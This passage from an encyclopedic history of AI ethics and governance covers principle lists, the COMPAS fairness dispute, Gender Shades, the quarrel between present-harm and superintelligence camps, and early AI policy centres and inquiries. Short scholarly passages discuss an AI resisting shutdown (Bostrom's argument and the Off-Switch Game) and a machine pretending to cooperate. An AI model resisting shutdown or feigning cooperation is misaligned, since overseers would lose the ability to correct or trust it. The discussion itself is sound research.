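| Transparency | 73 | Whether to disclose source code, the use of data or a system's limitations |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Whether to rely on technical standards or on a right to appeal |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | Whether harm mainly means discrimination, loss of privacy or physical injury |
| Responsibility | 60 | Whether only people can be accountable, or AI systems too |
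| Privacy | 47 | Whether to rely on technical protection or on new laws |

The counts measure shared vocabulary more than shared policy. Jobin and colleagues, for instance, counted words as broad as "communication" and "showing" under "transparency". They found that documents differed over what a principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. Private companies tended to propose technical solutions for transparency, while data-protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits. Only six documents mentioned solidarity and only 14 mentioned sustainability, both of which are in the final Montreal text.

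The sample also came mostly from rich countries. The United States and Britain produced more than a third of the documents, and no African or South American country issued one independently. "The global south is missing in the landscape," Jobin told Science|Business in September 2019. The search may have exaggerated this gap because it favoured texts in English.

Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, also asked whether agreement between lists could reflect a deep consensus that many groups reached independently, or a shallow one among groups that had read the same papers. The drafting histories support the second explanation at least in part. FLI distilled its list from earlier reports, and AI4People distilled its own partly from FLI's, so counting the two lists as independent support for a principle overstates the agreement.

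In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Greene, Hoffmann and Stark examined what such texts leave out. They chose seven statements issued between December 2015 and May 2018, including those of the Partnership on AI, OpenAI and the Montreal group, but not the Asilomar principles. They used frame analysis, a method for finding which problems and solutions a text treats as common sense. Greene coded the passages by theme, and Hoffmann and Stark reviewed the results.

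They identified seven themes, and the most important for policy was "better building". The statements treated AI as inevitable and ethics as a matter for experts in design, but did not examine business decisions as closely. No statement offered "not building" as a real alternative. The closest was the Toronto Declaration, a human-rights text on machine learning, which advised companies to consider not deploying a system if its risks were too high. Seven hand-picked texts cannot represent the whole field, and other readers might code them differently. But the finding largely fits the Asilomar list as well. One of its principles lets people choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", so a person could refuse to use a system, but none suggests that developers might decide not to build one.

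### When principles conflict

Whittlestone and colleagues compared AI ethics with medical ethics, where doctors and philosophers had decades of experience with general principles. Even the strongest supporters of principles in medicine accepted that doctors also need guidance on applying them to particular cases and balancing them when they conflict.

A committee of Britain's House of Lords, for example, considered it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. Suppose a hospital has a program that diagnoses a disease more accurately than doctors but cannot fully explain its diagnoses. Under the committee's rule the hospital could not use it, and some patients might die. If the hospital uses the program, it follows the principle of doing good but breaks the one on explanation. A list that contains both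 principles without ranking them does not help the hospital choose.

Some of the Asilomar principles conflict in similar ways. Under them, people should control the data they generate, and AI should benefit as many people as possible. But a medical program may need the records of patients who would refuse consent. Developers should also foster transparency and avoid cutting corners on safety, yet OpenAI came to see publication as a possible safety problem.

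Some conflicts may be temporary. Better methods could make an accurate program easier to explain, for example, so identifying the conflict helps researchers decide what to work on. Others require a choice between values, and Whittlestone and colleagues wanted the affected public to help make it. Stephen Cave, a co-author who had attended the Asilomar conference, later told the Nuffield Foundation that "principles alone are not enough".

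Whittlestone and colleagues also recognised why drafters avoid specific wording. Their example was companies' commitments not to develop technology for autonomous weapons. The commitments were precise enough to hold people to account, but they applied to only one sector, and many people rejected them.

### From principles to rules

The best defence of vague lists is that people have to agree on general aims before they can write detailed rules. Whittlestone and colleagues accepted that principles can be a basis for professional codes, technical standards and regulation. If so, later rules should contain recognisable versions of the principles, with the missing details filled in.

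The European Union offers some support for this defence. In April 2019 the European Commission's expert group, of which Floridi was a member, made explicability one of the four ethical principles in its voluntary guidelines. The preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to those guidelines, and the Act turns this principle into legal duties. Makers of high-risk systems must design them to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the results. People seriously affected by certain decisions based on such a system have a right to an explanation of the system's role.

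However, the lists left most of the difficult choices to legislators, who had to decide which systems were high-risk, who owed an explanation to whom, and how large the fines should be. They took much of the Act's structure from existing EU law on product safety. The principles helped supply aims and vocabulary, but there is no way to know whether the EU would have written a similar law without them.

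The IEEE went into more technical detail in its 2021 transparency standard, IEEE 7001, which grew out of the work on *Ethically Aligned Design*. It sets graded levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators, so an engineer can check whether a robot meets a given level. The standard is voluntary unless a law or a customer requires it.

A treaty can also make principles binding while leaving them vague. Ienca and Vayena, two of the researchers who had compared the 84 documents, wrote *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2020) for a committee of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states. The Council's treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, has articles on transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. Countries that join must ensure adequate transparency, but they have wide freedom to decide what is adequate.

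## Research and campaigning on bias and present harms

None of the 23 Asilomar principles mentions bias or discrimination, although Crawford and Whittaker, who attended the conference, were about to found an institute that studied both. They belonged to a community that had developed alongside FLI's and had its own workshops, campaigners and evidence. Its members studied software that already influenced who got a loan, a job or bail, and many wanted governments to regulate it.

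### From a workshop to a field

On 12 December 2014, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held a one-day workshop called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT ML) in Montreal, as part of NIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. A White House review had warned that year that decisions based on big data could discriminate even if nobody intended it. The workshop's abstract lists questions for computer scientists in response to that review, including which formal definitions of fairness are meaningful and how to test whether an existing program complies with a policy.

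The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who later wrote a bestseller on harmful algorithms, attended the workshop. In her blog post *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (mathbabe, 2014), she recalled that when she left her job to study these questions in 2011, nobody else was thinking about them as far as she knew. The workshop became an annual event, and FAT/ML (2018) announced that the fifth would be held in Stockholm in July 2018.

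By then a full conference had grown out of it. The first, called FAT* (now ACM FAccT), took place at New York University on 23 and 24 February 2018. Organisers expected over 450 people to hear 17 peer-reviewed papers. Computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists took part, and the funders included Google and Facebook.

Joy Buolamwini became interested in AI bias through an art project she made as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. The face-tracking software she used had trouble detecting her dark-skinned face, though it recognised a face she had drawn on her palm, and she finished the project wearing a white mask. In 2016 she founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against such failures through art and research. The League wants people to have a real choice about whether they deal with AI systems, and a remedy when the systems harm them.

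Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, launched the AI Now Institute at NYU on 15 November 2017. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* lists the institute's subjects as civil rights, biased data, safety and infrastructure, and labour. The institute worked with the ACLU to identify the communities that AI affected most. *The field of AI research is about to get way bigger than code* (Gershgorn, 2017) exaggerates in claiming that there was almost no research on how AI affects society, since FAT ML had already been running for three years. But much of FAT ML's work was technical, and AI Now also wanted to study the institutions that used the software.

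### The COMPAS dispute

American courts used a program called COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now part of equivant), to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 based on their records and their answers to a questionnaire. In Broward County, Florida, courts used the scores mainly when deciding whom to release before trial.

In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which compared two defendants. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old black woman, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter and soon dropped them. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had already served time for armed robbery, had shoplifted tools. COMPAS rated Borden high risk and Prater low risk. Two years later Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

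Two cases prove little, so ProPublica also tested the scores across thousands of defendants. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 and matched them to criminal records. To compare errors, they used 7,214 defendants they could follow for two years. They counted a new arrest in that time as reoffending, and any score above 4 as "higher risk".

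| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the data | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk score. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" this conclusion. Its defence is that a judge wants to know how likely a defendant with a given score is to reoffend, and a higher-risk score meant about the same likelihood for both races. Northpointe also criticised ProPublica's handling of the data. In their *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica's reporters admitted one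 error, which affected four of 10,985 defendants and did not change the result.

Northpointe and ProPublica had both calculated correctly, but they used different definitions of fairness. Northpointe's measure, predictive parity, requires that the same share of people rated higher risk go on to reoffend in each group. ProPublica's measure, error rate balance, requires each group to have the same rate of false alarms and the same rate of missed reoffenders. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that an imperfect score cannot satisfy both definitions when one group reoffends more often than the other.

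Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. In each group, a tool flags three-quarters of the people who will reoffend, and it is right about three-quarters of the people it flags.

- In group A it flags 60 people, of whom 45 reoffend and 15 do not. Since 40 people in the group never reoffend, the false-alarm rate is 15 out of 40, or 37.5%.
- In group B it flags 20 people, of whom 15 reoffend and 5 do not. Since 80 people never reoffend, the false-alarm rate is 5 out of 80, or about 6%.

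The warnings are equally reliable in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is six times as likely to receive one. To give group B the same false-alarm rate, the tool would have to flag 30 harmless people there instead of 5. Only 15 of its 45 warnings in group B would then be right, so a person who received a warning would have a 33% chance of reoffending in group B, compared with 75% in group A.

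Chouldechova expresses the general rule as an equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, called the base rate. PPV is the share of warnings that are right, FPR is the false-alarm rate and FNR is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false-alarm rates must differ, unless the tool never gives a false alarm. With Broward County's base rates, any tool that gave false alarms and had the same PPV and FNR for both groups would have had a false-alarm rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9.

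Courts cannot decide which measure to use from the equation alone. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and that the harm depends on what a court does with the score. If a higher-risk score meant 30 days in jail and a low score meant release, black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend on average about six days longer in jail than their white counterparts. If a higher-risk score led to help, such as drug treatment, black defendants would receive more of it because of the same errors.

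Northpointe's defence also relies on data that record arrests rather than crimes, a weakness the Partnership on AI identified in its 2019 report on pretrial detention. Part of the difference between 51% and 39% may therefore reflect policing. The same weakness affects ProPublica's error rates, because its reporters used the same records.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a different flaw. ProPublica had wrongly kept some reoffenders in its two-year data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. This mistake distorts the share of warnings that were right but has little effect on the error rates that ProPublica emphasised. The finding of unequal errors therefore still holds, although it does not show that Northpointe could have avoided them.

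### "Gender Shades" and the companies' responses

Buolamwini turned her experience with the mask into a test of commercial software. She worked with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who was at Microsoft Research when they published. In *Gender Shades* (2018), they first examined two existing test sets and found that about 80% of the people in one, which came from the US government, and 86% in the other had lighter skin. Only 4.4% of the people in the government set were darker-skinned women, so a program could have misclassified all of them and still scored over 95%.

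Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new set of faces from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point scale. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which made Face++. Each program only had to label a face male or female, so guessing would be right about half the time.

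| Company | Error rate, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Gap between best and worst group, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 0.8% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% | 16.7 points |

Two of the programs were wrong more than 46% of the time for women with the darkest skin type, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether this explained the result by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were good and the members varied in skin tone. All of Microsoft's errors there were still on darker-skinned women.

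Buolamwini sent the results to the companies before publication. IBM promised a service with a nearly tenfold increase in accuracy on darker-skinned women, according to Business Standard's *Facial recognition is accurate but only if you are a white man* (2018). IBM's Ruchir Puri told MIT News that the new model was not specifically a response to the paper, though the company had tested it against Buolamwini's concerns. Microsoft announced its own improvements that June, according to Corbett and Vanian's *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology* (2018).

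Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions and narrowed the gap, but IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women had only about halved. They also tested two companies that "Gender Shades" had not named, Amazon and Kairos, whose programs misclassified 31% and 22.5% of the darker-skinned women. The difference suggests that public criticism made the named companies improve faster, but it is not conclusive, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017.

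Amazon disputed the findings, arguing among other things that guessing a person's gender is a different task from recognising who the person is. More than 70 researchers defended the findings. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face recognition, rather than gender guessing, and found that many programs made more errors on some races, women and older people, although the differences were much smaller for the best programs.

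In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition. Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) traces the decision partly to "Gender Shades" and partly to that month's protests against racism. Better accuracy would not have satisfied all the critics, because a camera that recognises everyone equally well is also a better tool for mass surveillance. The Algorithmic Justice League also objects to companies using people's faces without consent, even if the software makes no mistakes.

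### AI Now's demands and the Toronto Declaration

In December 2018, AI Now published a report with ten recommendations that went much further than the tenets of the Partnership on AI, which it had joined the year before. AI Now asked governments to give existing regulators, such as those for health or education, the power to audit and monitor AI in their own fields. A health regulator that knows how hospitals work, for example, is better placed to judge a diagnostic program than a single AI agency would be.

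AI Now also wanted national laws to set clear limits on face recognition, and communities to have the right to reject it altogether. It was harsher about "affect recognition", software said to read a person's feelings or character from their face, and compared it to phrenology. It wanted consumer-protection agencies to apply truthful-advertising laws to claims about such software.

AI Now asked companies to waive trade secrecy when they sell software to governments. Northpointe, which had made no such waiver, kept its COMPAS formula secret, so ProPublica had to infer the program's behaviour from the results. AI Now also asked companies to protect employees who refuse unethical work, organise or report wrongdoing. Whittaker had helped to organise protests at Google that year. Outsiders could check whether a company had met these demands, which gave them more substance than a promise of fairness.

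Human-rights groups made similar demands in the Toronto Declaration, which Amnesty International and Access Now launched on 16 May 2018. Human Rights Watch was among its early supporters. Other groups had drawn up new principles for AI, but the Declaration started from the rights to equality and non-discrimination that governments had already accepted in treaties. The most important of these treaties was the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds most of the world's countries.

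The drafters argued that these duties still apply when a government uses machine learning or pays a company to do so. A government should therefore look for discriminatory effects before it adopts a system, keep checking while the system is in use, and tell the public where it uses such systems. The definition of discrimination in human-rights law covers a measure's effect as well as its purpose, so a victim does not have to prove that a programmer meant to discriminate.

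The legal argument is weaker for companies, because human-rights treaties mainly bind states. For the private sector, the drafters relied on the UN's non-binding guiding principles on business and human rights. They asked companies to identify possible discrimination, act to prevent it and publish what they had done. They also said that people harmed by a system should have access to an effective remedy from both governments and companies.

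Human-rights law gives the demands a firmer basis than a voluntary list does, but a court applying it to COMPAS would still face the hard decision of whether unequal error rates, or scores that mean different things for different groups, amount to discrimination.

### The argument that superintelligence is a distraction

Crawford made the best-known attack on the long-term agenda in *The New York Times* in June 2016, a month after ProPublica's story. She wrote that warnings from Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, but that "this hand-wringing is a distraction from the very real problems" of AI in use. In *Nature* that October, she and the law professor Ryan Calo, who had signed FLI's 2015 research letter, wrote that fears about the future were drawing researchers away from the risks of existing systems. The argument has four premises:

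- AI already harms people, above all those who have little power.
- Superintelligence is speculative, so it deserves much less weight than harms that people can document.
- The people who warn about superintelligence are mostly wealthy white men whom present harms rarely touch, so their priorities are a poor guide.
- Attention and money are limited, so whatever superintelligence receives comes at the expense of present harms.

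The evidence for present harm is strong and goes beyond COMPAS and "Gender Shades". The claim about speculation is more doubtful. Nobody in 2016 could measure the danger from superintelligence the way Buolamwini measured error rates, but a small chance of a very large disaster can still justify some preparation. AI has also become far more capable since then, so it is harder to dismiss very capable AI as too remote to matter.

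Crawford's point about wealthy white men explains why a group might overlook certain problems. People who have never feared a wrongful arrest may not think to study police software, and the near-term topics in San Juan did not include biased algorithms. But the background of the people who give a warning cannot show that it is false. Calling talk of superintelligence a "distraction" depends most on the premise that attention is limited. If people can worry about both superintelligence and biased software, then talk of superintelligence may be mistaken, but it does not harm the victims of biased software.

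### Attempts at reconciliation

Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" in a 2018 article. He thought they had a common opponent in the many AI researchers who built systems for intellectual interest and gave little thought to society, and that both sides would gain if more researchers felt responsible for the effects of their work. He also recommended that futurists often emphasise present AI, because policymakers cared more about it. This tactic is sensible, but it could confirm critics' suspicion that futurists talk about today's victims mainly to draw attention to future AI.

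Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led research centres at Cambridge, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2019 that the divide was a mistake because the problems are connected. Methods for making today's systems transparent and reliable may help with stronger ones, and rules that governments adopt now will affect what they can do later. For example, a regulator that has learned to inspect a bail program has staff and legal powers it could use on a more dangerous system. But testing for racial bias would not reveal whether a machine was pretending to cooperate, one of Bostrom's main worries.

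Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in 2020 that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions. Researchers can differ in whether they study present or much more advanced AI, whether they care about immediate or distant effects, how much uncertainty they accept, and whether they give priority to the most extreme outcomes. Face recognition that helps a dictatorship stay in power for generations involves present technology but has distant and extreme effects, so it fits neither label.

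This is the most useful of the three replies because it shows that two people can disagree on one question and agree on the rest. But none of the three fully answers Crawford. She also complained about who received money and who set the agenda, and clearer categories do not change that. Baum and Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked at institutes devoted to catastrophic risk, which had an interest in ending the quarrel.

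Belfield, a colleague of Ó hÉigeartaigh's, lists FAT ML, the Algorithmic Justice League and AI Now alongside OpenAI as products of a single "AI community" with fairly coherent aims. This makes the groups seem more united than they were. They all wanted companies and governments to take the effects of AI seriously, but Crawford had called the main concern of some of them a distraction.

### Does one concern crowd out the other?

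The best direct evidence comes from Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who published three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in 2025. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. Participants in every group remained more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

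In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Erich Grunewald looked at online searches, funding for organisations that work on present harms, and new policies. He found no sign that the surge of interest in existential risk that year had reduced attention to present harms. His data could not rule out that this attention would have grown faster without the surge, and his readers were mostly sympathetic to the long-term agenda.

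These results count against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of concern. They are weaker evidence about institutions, which have fixed budgets and limited staff. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and not on bias. Crawford had warned about this kind of choice, though the government gave security as its reason, not superintelligence.

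In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the US agency NIST had removed references to both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to outside researchers working with its AI safety institute. A government that wanted fewer limits on AI had dropped the terms used by both agendas. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, contains rules on bias in high-risk systems and separate rules on catastrophic risks from the most capable models. Lawmakers can therefore address both problems, but a single agency may still have to favour one.

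### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The critics have become more hostile to the long-term agenda since 2016. In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the race to build AGI came out of a group of ideologies that includes effective altruism. On this view, people who fear superintelligence and people who promise it help the same companies, because both present the technology as enormously powerful. AI Now's 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, made the related argument that companies use the prospect of AGI to excuse present harms and win public support.

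In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) extends this attack to the academic study of existential risk, which he accuses of serving the technology industry. Some of his criticism is fair, such as his objection that Russell and Tegmark write about aligning AI with human interests as though those interests were largely compatible, when people's goals conflict and some people have far more power than others. The Asilomar drafters had left the same question open.

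Grba is less convincing about Bostrom. He sees no reason why a program with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose, but in Bostrom's argument gaining power is only a step towards some other goal. Grba also cites strong disagreement among experts about whether AI is an existential risk, which is a reason for doubt but not for ignoring the subject.

In practice the two sides have moved somewhat closer. People from both signed The Elders' 2026 statement, and many critics of the industry also want the rules on monopolies and legal liability in FLI's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*. People who disagree about superintelligence can support the same liability law, since it would apply to a company whether its system caused a wrongful jailing or a catastrophe. They still disagree about whether superintelligence deserves attention at all, and whether the people who warn of it are allies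 or part of the problem.

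## Policy research centres and government inquiries

Critics of biased software and people who feared superintelligence both wanted governments to act, but in 2016 few officials knew enough about AI to judge what either group told them. Over the next two years, universities opened centres that could advise officials, and several governments held inquiries. Parliaments publish lists of witnesses, so the advisers' access is easy to show. Their influence is harder to show and requires evidence such as an official text that credits a proposal to the people who made it. Similar wording is weak evidence, since dozens of groups were using the same phrases by 2018.

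### The new centres

Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in August 2016. Open Philanthropy granted it $5,555,550 over five years, hoping to help establish AI safety as an academic field (*UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI*, 2016). Conn's *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) described the centre's focus as value alignment, with machines that learn what a person really wants.

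One of CHAI's best-known early results concerns the off switch. Bostrom had argued that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two Berkeley colleagues showed that a machine may lose this reason if it is unsure what its owner wants. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it simply acts, the expected value is 2. If it lets the owner decide, the owner will permit the action only when it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. In general, if *u* is the value of the action to the owner,

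E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0)

The left side is the value of letting the owner decide, and the right side is the best the robot can do by itself. The advantage disappears if the robot is certain about *u*, and it can reverse if the owner often makes mistakes.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence took on a much wider range of questions. Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) announced the centre's funding from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. The centre opened at Cambridge in October 2016, with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley as partners. Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former diplomat, ran it, and Huw Price was academic director. According to the University of Cambridge (2016), its first projects covered the regulation of autonomous weapons, transparent algorithms and the effects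 of AI on democracy. The centre's work thus included subjects from both the long-term and the present-harms agendas.

Allan Dafoe directed the Governance of AI Program at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). AI governance means both the norms, policies and institutions that steer how people build and use AI, and the study of them. On a Future of Life Institute podcast in August 2018, Dafoe called regulation "a very small subset" of governance, which also includes public opinion and habits that nobody planned. The group became an independent non-profit in 2021, so it survived FHI's closure. Dafoe moved to DeepMind.

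### *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*

In February 2018 researchers from several of these centres published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report on the deliberate use of AI to do harm. It covers only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. It leaves out superintelligence, unemployment and accidental harms such as bias, so the contributors did not have to agree about these.

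Cussins (2018) notes in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* that the report had 26 authors from 14 institutions. It grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford. Miles Brundage worked at FHI and Shahar Avin at CSER. Their co-authors included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI, Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Paul Scharre, who had just attacked "Slaughterbots" in print.

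The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence (2018) centrally argues that AI can reduce the work an attack requires. A criminal who sends the same email to a million people will fool very few of them. Spear phishing, in which the attacker writes a message for one particular victim, works much better, but someone has to research each victim. If software can do the research, the attacker can send personal messages to everyone. A 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues, with only about 100 participants, supports this forecast. In it, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in emails that an AI had researched and written, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam.

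Brundage and colleagues applied similar reasoning to three areas of security:

- Digital security covers attacks on computers and their users. Besides phishing, the report discusses automated hacking, imitation of a person's voice, and inputs designed to fool an AI system.
- Physical security covers attacks with drones, driverless cars and other machines, including the swarms of small drones that Russell had warned about.
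- Political security covers surveillance, propaganda and faked videos. A secret police force cannot employ enough people to read every message, but a program can read them all and pass the suspicious ones to an officer.

In late 2017, while Brundage and colleagues were writing their paper, "deepfakes" appeared on Reddit. Most were pornographic videos in which one person's face had been replaced with another's. Reddit and other sites soon restricted them. Brundage and colleagues thought the restrictions had probably slowed the spread of the technique, at least among less skilled users, and concluded that online platforms were important points of control.

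*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) made four main recommendations. They were mild, and none called for a specific law. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers and avoid impeding research without a comparable benefit. Researchers should consider possible misuse when they choose projects. Both groups should borrow good practice from fields such as computer security, where "red teams" attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. They should also bring more kinds of people into the discussion.

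### The dispute over publication

The most controversial question in the report was whether researchers should sometimes withhold their results. Brundage and colleagues proposed studying the idea further, without recommending it, and suggested several arrangements to examine. Researchers could assess the risks of a paper before publishing it, or share some results only with trusted organisations. A company could also let customers use a system over the internet without giving them a copy, which is how most leading AI companies now sell their models.

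The main precedent was computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the manufacturer and give it time to repair the flaw before publishing. This works because such flaws can be repaired. Toby Shevlane and Dafoe argued in 2020 that publishing AI research may help defenders less, because many misuses exploit people or institutions. For example, a software update cannot stop voters from being deceived by faked videos.

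Secrecy also prevents other researchers from checking or building on the work, and outsiders cannot tell why a company is withholding it. Brundage and colleagues warned that companies might cite misuse when their real motive was competition, and asked anyone who withheld results to explain the reasons publicly. OpenAI gave its reasons when it held back GPT-2 a year later. Clark was its policy director by then, so he could bring the report's ideas directly into the company.

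### Dafoe's research agenda

In August 2018, *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) set out a programme for the whole field. Dafoe concentrated on extreme risks and wrote mainly for people who already gave them priority, including effective altruists. The agenda described four possible catastrophes. AI could make a dictatorship almost impossible to overthrow, or set off a war between great powers. People could build superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values. Even without these disasters, competition could force everyone to keep giving up things they value to keep up with their rivals.

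Dafoe divided the research into three clusters, and compared them to the work of building a new city:

- The technical landscape corresponds to the price and strength of steel. Researchers ask what AI systems will be able to do, how soon, and how much time and money safety will require. They also ask whether outsiders could recognise a safe system, since otherwise inspectors could not check compliance with an agreement.
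- AI politics corresponds to the conflicting wishes of developers, residents and businesses. Researchers study how companies, governments and the public will compete over AI, and how they might avoid harming one another.
- Ideal governance corresponds to the master plan. Researchers ask what people would build if they could cooperate, and whose values it should serve.

In the politics cluster, Dafoe paid particular attention to races, in which developers skimp on safety to finish first. He asked whether the danger grows as the leader's margin shrinks, as Bostrom's six-month example suggests, and considered this plausible but still in need of testing.

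Dafoe described four kinds of international body that could end an AI race. The weakest would only set safety standards. The next would also check whether countries complied and authorise sanctions against those that did not. A stronger body could enforce the rules itself. The strongest would develop the dangerous technology and hold a monopoly on it, as American officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946. That plan failed, and Dafoe acknowledged that great powers might not give up enough control even to an inspectorate. He thought agreement on AI would be difficult because compliance is hard to define and verify. He saw some hope in the relatively cooperative relations between China and the West, but by 2022 American restrictions on chip exports had badly strained them.

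Dafoe called ideal governance the least developed cluster. He suggested making commitments early, while nobody knows who will get rich from AI, because people may agree to share wealth they do not yet have. OpenAI's profit cap was such a commitment, but OpenAI dropped it after becoming very valuable. Early commitments therefore need someone who can enforce them later.

### The White House reports of 2016

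Several governments had already taken advice on AI by the time Dafoe published. In 2016 the Obama administration held a series of public workshops on AI, including one in New York led by Crawford and Whittaker, and invited written comments, which MIRI and others submitted. In October it published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which made 23 recommendations, and a separate plan for government research. A report on automation and jobs followed in December.

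The officials thought that general AI was at least decades away, and that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. They thought the best way to prepare for later problems was to deal with present problems of safety, privacy and security. Yet their research plan included self-modifying machines and methods for teaching machines human values, both of which FLI's priorities paper had covered in 2015. FLI may have influenced the plan, but other researchers were also working on these subjects.

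Donald Trump took office a month after the last report, and his administration preferred to remove barriers to AI development. In August 2018 he signed a defence law that created a 15-member National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Horvitz, who had chaired the AAAI panel ten years earlier, became a member. By then Jessica Cussins of FLI had catalogued AI strategies from 27 countries. She said on the FLI podcast that most countries had strategies but no concrete policies.

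### The House of Lords inquiry

Britain's House of Lords, the unelected chamber of Parliament, appointed a committee on AI in June 2017. The committee drew on 280 witnesses over nine months, according to Inside Privacy's *Covington Artificial Intelligence Update*. According to a commentary from The Entrepreneurs Network, a think tank, Bostrom appeared before the committee and FHI sent written evidence about long-term safety. In *AI*, an article for the Society for Computers and Law, a committee member cites the warnings from Musk and Hawking as part of the background to the inquiry.

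The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had therefore heard the case for taking superintelligence seriously, but it was not persuaded. In *AI in the UK* (2018), published that April, it concluded that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". It opposed new AI-specific laws at that stage and proposed a voluntary code. UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) lists the code's five principles, the first of which is that people should develop AI "for the common good and benefit of humanity". This closely resembles the last Asilomar principle, but many other lists contained similar phrases, so the committee could have found the idea elsewhere.

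The evidence of influence is much better for the committee's advice on misuse. On 16 November 2017 its members visited Cambridge, where researchers from the Leverhulme Centre told them that AI researchers could be naive about how others might use their work, and suggested that around 1% of AI research, on applications with a high risk of misuse, should remain unpublished. The committee put this to Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science, who pointed out that 3D printing produces both illegal guns and medical advances. He preferred guidelines to fixed rules, and Chris Hankin of Imperial College agreed.

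The Lords committee asked universities and research councils to fund AI projects only if applicants explained how others might misuse the work and what they would do to prevent it. This was a milder remedy than secrecy for a problem the Cambridge researchers had raised. The committee's report also cites *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in a note on personalised scam emails. The influence on the committee is therefore documented, although the committee could only make recommendations.

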